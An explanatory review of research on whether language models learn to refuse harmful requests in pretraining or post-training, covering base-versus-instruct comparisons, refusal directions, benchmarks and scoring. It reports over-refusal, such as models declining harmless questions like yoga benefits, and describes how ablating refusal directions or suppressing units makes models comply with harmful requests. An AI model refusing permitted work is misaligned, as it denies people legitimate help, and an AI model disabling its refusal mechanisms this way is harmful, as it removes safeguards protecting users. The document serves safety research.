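# Refusal in language models: learned in post-training or already present in the base model?

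## What refusal is and how researchers compare base and instruct models

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a fraud and it says it can't help, that is a safety refusal. The reply sometimes includes a reason or a harmless alternative. When a model declines because it lacks the answer ("I don't know"), researchers call it a knowledge refusal. The word "refusal" on its own usually means a safety refusal. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, often because its wording resembles that of a harmful one.

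Developers make a chat model in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the base model into an instruct model, or chat model. Instruct models usually decline plainly harmful requests, and researchers disagree about where this behaviour comes from. Some think post-training creates it, while others think pretraining already teaches it and post-training only strengthens it. Another view is that refusal belongs to the assistant character that a chat model plays. The natural test is to compare a base model with the instruct model built from it. The comparison is awkward because a base model doesn't hold conversations and because "the model can refuse" has more than one meaning.

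### From text predictor to chat model

During pretraining, a model processes text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to better predict each next token (a word or part of a word). This objective doesn't reward answering anyone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how such a line would continue on a random webpage. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

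Larger base models also just continue the text they are given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. A base model may also respond to a question with more questions, because training text contains lists of questions (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). It can therefore continue a harmful request without either refusing it or helping with it.

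Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Developers can teach refusal directly at this stage by pairing questions that invite harmful answers with replies that decline.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. For a harmful request, the better answer might be a refusal. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced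 the method, describes it as using a simple loss and no reinforcement learning.

Why bother with the worse answers at all? Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers from a dialogue dataset and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. It rose too. Fine-tuning had taught the model what dialogue looks like, and the bad answers were also dialogue. Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), does both jobs in a single step by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss:

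loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × odds-ratio loss

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives it. The added term shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets the term's weight. If the result carries over to refusal, training on examples of declining may not be enough to make the harmful answer less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule, such as one that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Such a rule does not reward refusing a harmful request, so whether this stage strengthens refusal depends on what the developers choose to score.

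The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion that favour mathematics, code and question answering, and training on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow. The team deliberately included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for these later stages. This matters when comparing base and instruct models, because if the Olmo 3 base model declines a request, that behaviour may not come from ordinary web text.

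OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its post-training procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting, since the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert thinks this is roughly right for light post-training but not for recent models with heavy reinforcement learning. Writing a polite "no" takes little skill, so the small scale of post-training is weak evidence about where refusal comes from. An explanation of refusal has to account for when the model refuses. Learning to follow instructions doesn't automatically teach a model to refuse, either. OpenAI warned that InstructGPT could be easier to misuse because it was better at following instructions, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

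### What "the model can refuse" may mean

In the weakest sense, refusal is a capability, meaning that at least one prompt gets the model to refuse. Almost any competent base model should meet this standard if the prompt includes a few examples of someone declining. A different claim is that the model has harm recognition, meaning that harmful and harmless requests produce different internal states, whether or not the difference affects the reply. Most people use "refusal" to mean a disposition to decline harmful requests in ordinary use.

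A disposition is best written as a profile of probabilities:

P(refuse | request, context)

A model's refusal profile gives the probability that it will refuse a particular request in a particular context. Context includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), any earlier messages, and the prompt format, which is the text wrapped around the request. A refusal rate summarises part of this profile. It is the share of a set of requests that the model declines, given a stated prompt format and scoring rule.

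Refusing harmful requests is easy for a model that refuses everything, so researchers also need the rate on harmless ones. The gap between the two is selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, researchers give two models the same harmful and harmless requests, once as plain questions and once after an instruction to decline anything harmful.

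| | Plain question: harmful / harmless | With the instruction: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% / 1% | 90% / 5% |
| Model B | 95% / 4% | 97% / 6% |

Both models have the capability. With the instruction, their selectivity is similar, at 85 points for A and 91 for B, so a researcher who tested only with the instruction would call them nearly equal. On plain questions, A drops to 9 points while B stays at 91. If 95% of harmful requests arrive as plain questions, model A declines 14% of all harmful requests and model B declines about 95%.

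Selectivity can also mislead on its own. A model that declined 95% of harmful requests and 86% of harmless ones would score 9 points, the same as model A on plain questions, even though model A declines almost nothing. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how models judge texts, uses a distinction from psychology between sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart, and the criterion is how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other. Training that made a model more reluctant to answer any request would shift its criterion but might not change its sensitivity.

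In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The base model refused 21% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, so some base models do refuse. A version post-trained only with SFT refused 99% and 1% respectively, and the full instruct model refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 20 points in the base model and 98 in both post-trained versions.

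Context can change these rates without any training. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model harmless questions that sound harmful. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

Whether refusal comes from pretraining or post-training is often confused with a separate question, whether refusal is fixed or changes with context. Post-training could teach a model to refuse only in the chat format, and pretraining could in principle teach it to refuse in every format. "Already present" here means present before post-training. Models also learn whatever they get from pretraining, so the dispute is about which stage taught them to refuse.

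### Activations, directions and steering

Replies alone can't show whether a model recognizes harm, so researchers look inside it. A model processes a prompt in several dozen successive layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state, called an activation, for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Each activation is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

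The usual way to find a direction in that space is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is an average activation, and r is the vector from the harmless average to the harmful one. For example, if a toy model's activations have two numbers each and average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, then r = (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number.

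To compare arrows from two models, researchers use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a second toy model gave an arrow of (0, 2), its cosine with (2, 0) would be 0. Both models would separate harmful from harmless, but along unrelated directions. The comparison assumes that the numbers in one model's activations correspond to those in the other's. This is reasonable for an instruct model that started from the base model's weights, though long post-training could make it less so. Du and colleagues used this measure on the base, SFT and instruct versions of the same model.

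A direction in a model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests without influencing the reply. Laubrock found a similar gap outside refusal when he compared six base models with their post-trained versions using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations. On statements with and without negation, the probes recovered whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. On another task, telling human writing from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average, even though the information was available inside the models. A base model might likewise contain the information that a request is harmful without using it in its reply.

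In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or remove it, to test whether it affects the model's replies. If adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, it is enough to produce refusal. If removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, the model was relying on it. Researchers call a direction that passes such tests a "refusal direction". They can also take a direction from one model and use it to steer another, which they call transfer.

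Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prompted much of this work with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some families were trained with preference optimisation and others relied on fine-tuning. In each model, the team found a single difference-in-means direction that largely controlled refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refusal rates fell sharply when the team removed the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

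The yoga reply suggests that the name "refusal direction" may be inaccurate, because a direction that represented danger in general might produce the same sort of answer. Arditi and colleagues grant that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger". They present the work as an existence proof, since they searched a set of candidates for the direction with the strongest effect on refusal. Later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. All 13 models were chat models, so the experiment shows how refusal works after post-training but not whether the base models already had the same mechanism.

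### Test sets and scoring

Studies of refusal often use the same four sets of requests. Two are AdvBench, a 2023 collection of plainly harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection from the same year that includes everyday requests like the question about yoga. Many studies, including the one by Du and colleagues, find their directions by contrasting these two sets. The pairing is convenient, but the sets differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, so a difference in means captures all three.

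*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) controls for topic by pairing each of its 100 harmful requests, which span ten categories, with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with one to describe businesses that have misused donations. Because 18% of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, an older set, a study that uses both has to remove the overlap, as Arditi and colleagues did.

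XSTest checks whether a question's wording misleads a model into refusing. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe contrasts, many of which differ from a safe question by only a few words. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will wrongly refuse a question about killing a Python process. A model that refuses almost nothing on Alpaca can look much worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones on XSTest, so near-zero refusal on Alpaca is weak evidence of good judgement.

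Researchers then have to decide which replies are refusals. Röttger and colleagues did it by hand, with three labels: full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, which covers replies that decline and then answer anyway. Hand labelling is slow, so most studies automate it. The method that takes less compute is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", at the opening of the reply or anywhere in it. The alternative is to have a second language model, called a judge model, classify the reply.

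Phrase matching does well when refusals are formulaic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that it matched human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, against 96.3% for the judge model WildGuard. It did worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), where people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. It was right on 77.5% of them and missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly, while a fine-tuned judge reached 90.0%. The mix of models probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Röttger and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 declined in nearly the same short sentence every time, while other models were wordier and more varied.

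The weakness of phrase matching is more serious for base models, which have not been trained to use the stock phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a base version of Google's Gemma had an over-refusal rate on XSTest of 0.4% by phrase matching and 3.2% by a judge model. If these rates cover all 250 safe questions, they correspond to one refusal and eight refusals. The numbers are small, but undercounting a base model's refusals makes post-training look more responsible for refusal than it is. For the fine-tuned versions, the judge model generally gave lower rates than phrase matching.

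Judges also have trouble with borderline replies. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between labels was 97% for refusals but only 49% for partial refusals. Some teams write rules for such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply that stays on a harmful topic but contains nothing usable as a refusal, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. Another team could reasonably label the first kind of reply partial compliance and get a different refusal rate from the same text.

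A reply that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily help the user. For example, a base model may respond to a dangerous question with four more questions. Chao and colleagues compared automatic methods for identifying replies that actually comply with a harmful request. A phrase-matching rule agreed with expert labels only 56% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a judge built on Llama 3 70B. The rule mainly erred by counting harmless replies as harmful.

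Researchers can reduce the rambling by wrapping the request in a format, such as the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", that makes a reply the likely continuation. The format can also affect how often a model refuses, so if the instruct model gets its chat template and the base model gets the bare question, the difference between their refusal rates reflects both training and formatting.

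## The view that post-training creates refusal

On one view, base models have no working mechanism for refusal, and post-training supplies one. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research conclude that refusal is "crystallized during post-training rather than a pre-existing capability". On their account, a base model already contains units (small components of a layer, each with a single number as its activation) that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, and post-training turns this sensitivity into a "gate" that determines whether the model answers.

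Reblitz-Richardson (2026) goes further in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, calling the refusal gate "a fresh post-training construction" with only a weak precursor in the base model.

Every base model that Herring and colleagues tested refused at least a couple of harmful requests, so these models could already refuse before post-training. The claim worth testing is that post-training creates the disposition to refuse and the mechanism behind it, rather than the capability.

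### The comparison of eight pairs

Herring and colleagues compared eight base models with the instruct models built from them. Four pairs come from Meta's Llama 3 series and four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models range from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the team identified a small set of units that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, then suppressed those units and counted refusals on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

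Proponents of the view that post-training creates refusal point to units found mostly in the last few layers of both base and instruct models. Intervening on these units changes whether an instruct model refuses, but in a base model it changes only the content of the text. Since the units are in the same part of the network in both models, proponents conclude that post-training must have changed the units' function and not their location.

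When asked how to pick a lock, for example, the smallest Llama base model just repeated the question. With the units suppressed, it wrote that lock picking is a skill people can learn, and with the units amplified, it began a sentence about padlocks. The instruct version refused without intervention, complied with the units suppressed, and refused more firmly with them amplified.

The table gives refusal rates before and after suppression. Herring and colleagues tested the instruct models twice, and the base-model figures use the same format as the second test.

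| Model | Base | Instruct, main test | Instruct, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% → 0.0% | 90% → 34% | 43.4% → 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% → 8.1% | 84% → 47% | 57.6% → 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% → 2.0% | 90% → 34% | 88.9% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.1% → 3.0% | 86% → 18% | 72.7% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.1% → 3.0% | 93% → 12% | 97.0% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.1% → 11.1% | 90% → 58% | 92.9% → 34.3% |
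| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.2% → 16.2% | 87% → 2% | 82.8% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.4% → 21.2% | 78% → 8% | 65.7% → 5.1% |

The instruct result is solid but slightly overstated. Herring and colleagues' core finding is that refusal fell by more than half in all the instruct models, but in the main test two of the eight showed smaller drops. These were still large, at 44% for Llama 3.2 3B and 36% for Qwen2.5 3B. More interestingly, fewer refusals didn't always mean more help. When a judge model rated how far the replies complied, scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models.

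### How much refusal the base models had to lose

Herring and colleagues summarise the base results as "no change in refusal behavior", but a floor effect limits how large a drop at least half of the base models in the table could show. A base model that refuses 4% of requests can't drop by more than 4 percentage points, so even an intervention that eliminated its refusals would appear to have almost no effect.

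The percentages fit 99 scored replies per model better than 100 (43.4% is 43 out of 99). If each model had 99, Llama 1B, 3B and 8B and Qwen 1.5B together refused 15 times before the intervention and 13 times after it, so these four models provide very little evidence either way.

The other four refused 81 times before and 51 times after, a drop of 37%. Qwen2.5 72B, which started with the most refusals, went from 35 to 21, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 12 to 3. If we treat the before and after runs as independent samples, chance would produce a drop as large as either of these less than one time in twenty. Among eight models, luck could explain one such drop but is less likely to explain two. "No change" is therefore the wrong description for the models where a change was easiest to see.

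Still, the base models seem to have responded less than the instruct models. In the second test, the eight instruct models went from 595 refusals to 141, a drop of 76%. The same proportional drop would have left the four base models that refused more often with about 19 refusals instead of 51. The data therefore support a weaker effect in base models, which is a much smaller claim than that the mechanism does nothing until post-training.

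Even the weaker effect is hard to interpret. Herring and colleagues report no control in which they suppress randomly chosen units, which matters because a base model that already rambles might refuse less after almost any disturbance. They also give no refusal rates on harmless requests, so it isn't clear that the base models were refusing because the requests were harmful.

The weak effect may also be due to how the units were chosen. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared ways of choosing units and found that a unit's activity predicts its importance much less well than estimates of its influence on the output do. If that applies here, the search may have missed units in the base models that mattered for refusal.

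In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an apparent direct counterexample. They used a different search on three base models that refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests, and in each they found a sparse set of units whose removal eliminated or almost eliminated refusal. The models complied with harmful requests much less often when a random set of the same size was removed instead.

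This shows that a base model's refusals can depend on a small part of the network, but it doesn't quite show that pretraining built a refusal mechanism. Yu and colleagues optimised their choice of units on examples of refusing and complying, so that the chosen units would refuse on their own and the rest of the model would comply. The resulting sets refused every harmful request in a separate dataset, which no intact base model came close to doing. The search may have combined units that normally serve several functions into a set that refuses. Still, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that intervening on units in a base model only changes the topic.

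### Problems with the baselines and the sample outputs

The two sets of instruct baselines in the table differ, even though they describe the same unmodified models on the same requests. Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of requests in the main test and 43.4% in the second. Herring and colleagues explain that they used fewer examples to find the units in the second test, but that could only affect refusal rates after the intervention, and the baselines were measured before it.

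Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompt format, the sampling or the scoring. Six of the eight instruct models refused less in the second test. If the base figures come from the same setup, whatever lowered the instruct rates may have lowered the base rates too. The team scored responses by matching keywords, which probably made the figures less reliable.

Herring and colleagues also do not state which prompt format the base models received. The sample outputs suggest that they received bare questions. One base model repeated the question about the lock, and another continued it with a remark about wanting to pick the lock on a door. If the instruct models received their usual chat template, the difference in format accounts for some of the contrast.

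A better test is to try to make base models refuse more, which avoids the floor because a model that refuses 4% of requests has plenty of room to go up. Herring and colleagues write that steering base models "never results in refusal", but they give no refusal rates for amplification in base models. The evidence they print is one question put to two base models, and that question was also on the short list they used to find the units. The instruct version of the larger model didn't refuse more under amplification either, but fell into repetition instead.

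Nous Research's post about the work, *Model Neuroscience*, has milder wording. It describes "little behavioral change" in base models and lists a comparison of base and instruct circuits as future work.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) post-trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models for safety. They then ran each base model while replacing the activations of selected units with those from its post-trained version. This made the base models' answers much safer, as rated by a separate model trained to score harm. On one set of harmful prompts, it closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the base and post-trained scores in all three models. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen units had no such effect.

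This result fits the idea that post-training changes what existing units do. The rest of the base model could already turn the new activations into a safer answer. But the post-trained model was reading the same text and supplying those activations for every token, so the base model never had to detect on its own when caution was needed. The score also measures safety in general, so both harmless answers and refusals would raise it.

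### What post-training adds

The claim about location should be narrower. In the two pairs that Herring and colleagues examined layer by layer, the refusal units were mostly in the last few layers of both the base and instruct models. But so were the units that distinguished capital cities and those that tracked subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the late position is a general feature of these networks. The refusal units also mostly differed between the base and instruct models. Of the top 200 in each instruct model, only 17 were also in the base model's list for Llama 3.2 1B, and 28 for Qwen2.5 3B.

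The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that post-training replaces the mechanism. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on a single checkpoint, the sets they found shared only about 26% of their units, although each set could produce refusal by itself. Two sets can therefore differ a lot even when the model hasn't changed.

A study with a finer measure gives the view better support. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how far each part of the network pushed the model towards words that typically open a refusal and away from words that open a helpful reply, then subtracted the push on harmless requests from the push on harmful ones. This measure can show differences even between models that never refuse.

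Weng and colleagues found that the push towards refusal was stronger after post-training in all 18 pairs of base and instruct models, while harmful and harmless requests were about as easy to tell apart in the base models as in the instruct models. The main comparison used chat templates for the instruct models but not for the base models, so they repeated the test on six pairs with identical text, measuring at the same token. The score for the push towards refusal again rose in all six, from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.7 to 1.1 in one Qwen pair.

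Under these matched conditions, five of the six base models already had a positive score, meaning they leaned slightly towards refusing harmful requests before post-training. This fits the view that post-training strengthens refusal better than the view that it creates it. The matched test also removed most of an apparent shift towards the late layers, as the share of the push coming from the last quarter of the network rose in only two of the six pairs. However, like phrase matching, the measure depends on typical refusal words and may underestimate refusal in base models.

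To find out when the refusal mechanism forms, researchers need checkpoints from during training. Reblitz-Richardson used Olmo 3's checkpoints and found that the model's directions for moral content were close to their final form by the end of pretraining. But the base model's nearest equivalent to a refusal direction had little in common with the instruct model's refusal direction (cosine similarity of about 0.155), and the similarity didn't grow across 13 successive checkpoints. If pretraining were gradually building the later mechanism, one would expect the similarity to grow.

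However, all 13 checkpoints come from the third and last stage of base training, after the model had already seen instruction data in midtraining. The flat line across them rules out a late drift towards the instruct model's mechanism, but most of pretraining remains unexamined.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that in a series of released Olmo checkpoints, a direction that controls refusal was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The base checkpoint hardly refused, so the same floor effect could explain why no working direction was found there. Du and colleagues also found that directions from base models generally failed to steer their post-trained versions, which is at least consistent with post-training creating something new.

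There is good evidence that post-training greatly strengthens refusal and changes how the network produces it. The experiment by Herring and colleagues doesn't establish the stronger claim that base models contain no working refusal mechanism, and the results of Yu and colleagues are evidence against it.

### What the view would mean for developers

If post-training creates the disposition to refuse, developers should focus on that stage to shape refusals. The example refusals, preference pairs and scoring rules used there would determine what the model refuses. Adding refusals to the pretraining data would bring little benefit, and developers would learn little about how a chat model will behave by testing its base model.

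The figures from Herring and colleagues give that last point some support. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest refusal rate of the eight base models, but its instruct version had the lowest of the eight instruct models in the main test. Using base refusal rates to choose the safest starting point would therefore not have helped a developer here. However, eight models from two developers are too few to establish a rule, and the instruct models' rates were too close together to rank with much confidence.

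Weng and colleagues suggest that improving safety may require strengthening the step from recognising harm to refusing, since base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. More training on recognition alone might not strengthen that step.

Yu and colleagues recommend that developers examine the base model first. Before post-training, they located the units that support refusal, then let safety training change only those units. Across three models and two training methods, the resulting models complied with harmful requests less often than models given ordinary safety training, and refused 58% fewer harmless requests. The method also worked better than restricting training to a random set of units. These results suggest that a base model's internal structure can help developers decide how to train it, even though its refusal rate may be a poor predictor of the chat model's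 behaviour.

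## The view that pretraining already teaches models to refuse

The text a base model learns from contains many people turning down requests. Forum members refuse to explain how to get into someone else's account, and characters in novels decline to join a robbery. When a prompt looks like a user asking an assistant for help with a crime, a refusal is a fairly likely next line. On this view, pretraining teaches a model how to refuse and roughly when, and post-training mainly makes it refuse more often.

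This view requires that a base model's refusals mostly follow harmful requests, and that post-training later uses the mechanism behind those refusals. There is evidence for both, although the evidence for the second comes from very few models.

### The refusal direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models, but in an appendix they asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or repurposes one that already exists in the base model. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to four chat models and their base models. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction.

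Much as in the chat models, the base models' activations had a high similarity with the refusal direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation exists before fine-tuning, which then "repurposes" it for refusal.

The same appendix states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, so by "repurposes" Arditi and colleagues mean that the direction had some other role in the base model, perhaps representing harm. They didn't steer the base models in this experiment, so it shows that the direction is active in a base model when a request is harmful, but not that it affects what the model writes.

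This result and Reblitz-Richardson's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Reblitz-Richardson found that the base version of Olmo 3 had only a weak precursor of the instruct model's refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. Suppose a chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and its base model's activations average (1, 6) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones. Harmful requests then score higher on average along the chat model's direction in the base model too. But the cosine similarity between the two models' directions is only 1/√37, or about 0.16, because the base model's two averages differ mostly in the second coordinate.

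A similarity of 0.155 is also higher than expected by chance. Reblitz-Richardson calculated that two unrelated directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.012, and that 95% of random directions with a spread similar to that of the model's activations would have a cosine below 0.070. The base model therefore has a small part of the later direction, which is enough to call it a "precursor" but not to claim that the mechanism was already complete before post-training.

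### Three base models that refuse

In September 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda tested the assumption that base models don't refuse. They gave the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench to three base models (Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each, which for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna. Du and colleagues later built on this work.

The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. A high refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't by itself show that a model is responding to harm. Du and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, a gap that would not appear if it were producing stock phrases at random.

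The prompt format differed between models. Qwen's base model handled the chat template well, which surprised the team. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so they used a modified version that labelled the replying party "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's system prompt because it might have taught the base model how to behave. They always chose the most probable next token and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase.

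Kissane and colleagues expected this rule to miss some refusals, especially from base models. They also warned against relying much on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. They still concluded that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests without special encouragement.

They then used steering to find out how the base models refused. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, close to the chat models' average, and also led them to refuse harmless requests. Directions from either the base models or the chat models worked, and the replies differed only slightly.

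The experiment by Herring and colleagues lacked this upward test. They amplified a small set of units, whereas Kissane and colleagues added a direction. Du and colleagues also added a direction, which they took from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, to that same model, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. Changing the activations of at least some base models can therefore make them refuse.

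Kissane and colleagues also removed the direction to test whether the base models relied on it to refuse. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 then almost entirely stopped refusing, as the chat models had in the study by Arditi and colleagues. Because adding the direction induced refusal and removing it prevented refusal, both before and after post-training, the team concluded that chat training had reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models.

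### Why LLaMA 1 looked different

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, similar to the other two base models, Qwen and Gemma. But those two often refused in the style of a chat model, while LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt replies. Its chat version, Vicuna, wrote long, moralising ones.

Steering made the difference clearer. Adding a direction still induced refusals in LLaMA 1, but the base model's direction often produced what the team called "incompetent refusals", in which the model said it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing a direction didn't stop the base model from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, removal worked with the chat model's direction but not with the base model's.

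Kissane and colleagues read this as a sign that chat training changed the refusal mechanism more drastically in LLaMA 1 than in the other two. The base model's refusals may not depend on any single direction. Or the model may have been weaker, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has about a fourteenth as many parameters and behaved much more like a chat model. But Qwen is newer and may have had better training data.

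LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals, such as "I don't know how to do that", are closer to knowledge refusals than to safety refusals, and people say such things about difficult requests whether or not they are harmful. LLaMA 1 may therefore have refused harmful requests partly because few people know how to carry them out. Testing it on JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which match the harmful ones by topic, would help settle this.

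### Starting a refusal and finishing one

Kissane and colleagues credited Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) with earlier evidence of refusal in base models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi's team gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. A GPT-4 judge gave the top harmfulness score to 68.6% of Llama's replies and 85.4% of Gemma's.

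Those numbers measure harm rather than refusal, so Kissane and colleagues relied on correspondence with the author to learn that some of the other replies were refusals. If no refusal received the top score, the refusal rates were at most 31.4% for Llama 2 and 14.6% for Gemma.

A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the pretraining view. It helps to split the probability of a typical refusal into two parts:

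P(refusal) = P(opening) × P(rest declines | opening)

The first factor is the chance that the reply begins with something like "I cannot", and the second is the chance that the model then goes on to decline. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening and let the base models continue. After "I apologize, but I cannot", 2.1% of Llama 2's replies and 1.0% of Gemma's were harmful. Shorter openings also reduced harmful replies, but by less. With "I cannot", the rates were 16.4% and 8.7%.

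Qi and colleagues argue that a model can be expected to learn during pretraining to keep refusing once it has started, because people who begin by declining don't usually go on to do what they were asked. They compared the next-token predictions of chat and base models at each point in harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, which suggests that post-training mainly changed how responses begin.

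A base model can thus already finish a refusal. But whether it refuses depends almost entirely on the first factor, which the researchers set themselves in this experiment. The results would have been much the same if the base models couldn't recognise harm at all. The experiment shows that post-training needs to change very little text to produce a refusal. The evidence that base models start refusing at the right moments comes from comparisons of harmful and harmless requests, such as the one by Du and colleagues.

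### What the pretraining data contained

The most serious objection to these results is that the base models could have picked up refusal from another model's post-training. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time Google trained Gemma 2 and Alibaba trained Qwen 1.5, people were posting ChatGPT's replies all over the web, including its refusals. The base models may have learned from those pages.

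Critics of the experiment added that developers pretrain models on more than web text. Alibaba has said that it pretrained Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. It said it had also used instruction data in pretraining previous Qwen models. That would explain why the base version of Qwen 1.5 worked so well with a chat template. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that they had learned of these practices only after publishing, and listed them as a limitation.

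Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. Filtering can raise the share of refusals in the data, and so make a model more likely to refuse, even if nobody adds any refusals. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the raw data contains 100 harmful requests, 10 answered with a refusal and 90 with help. If the filter removes 80 of the helpful replies and keeps all the refusals, the share of refusals rises from 10% to 50%.

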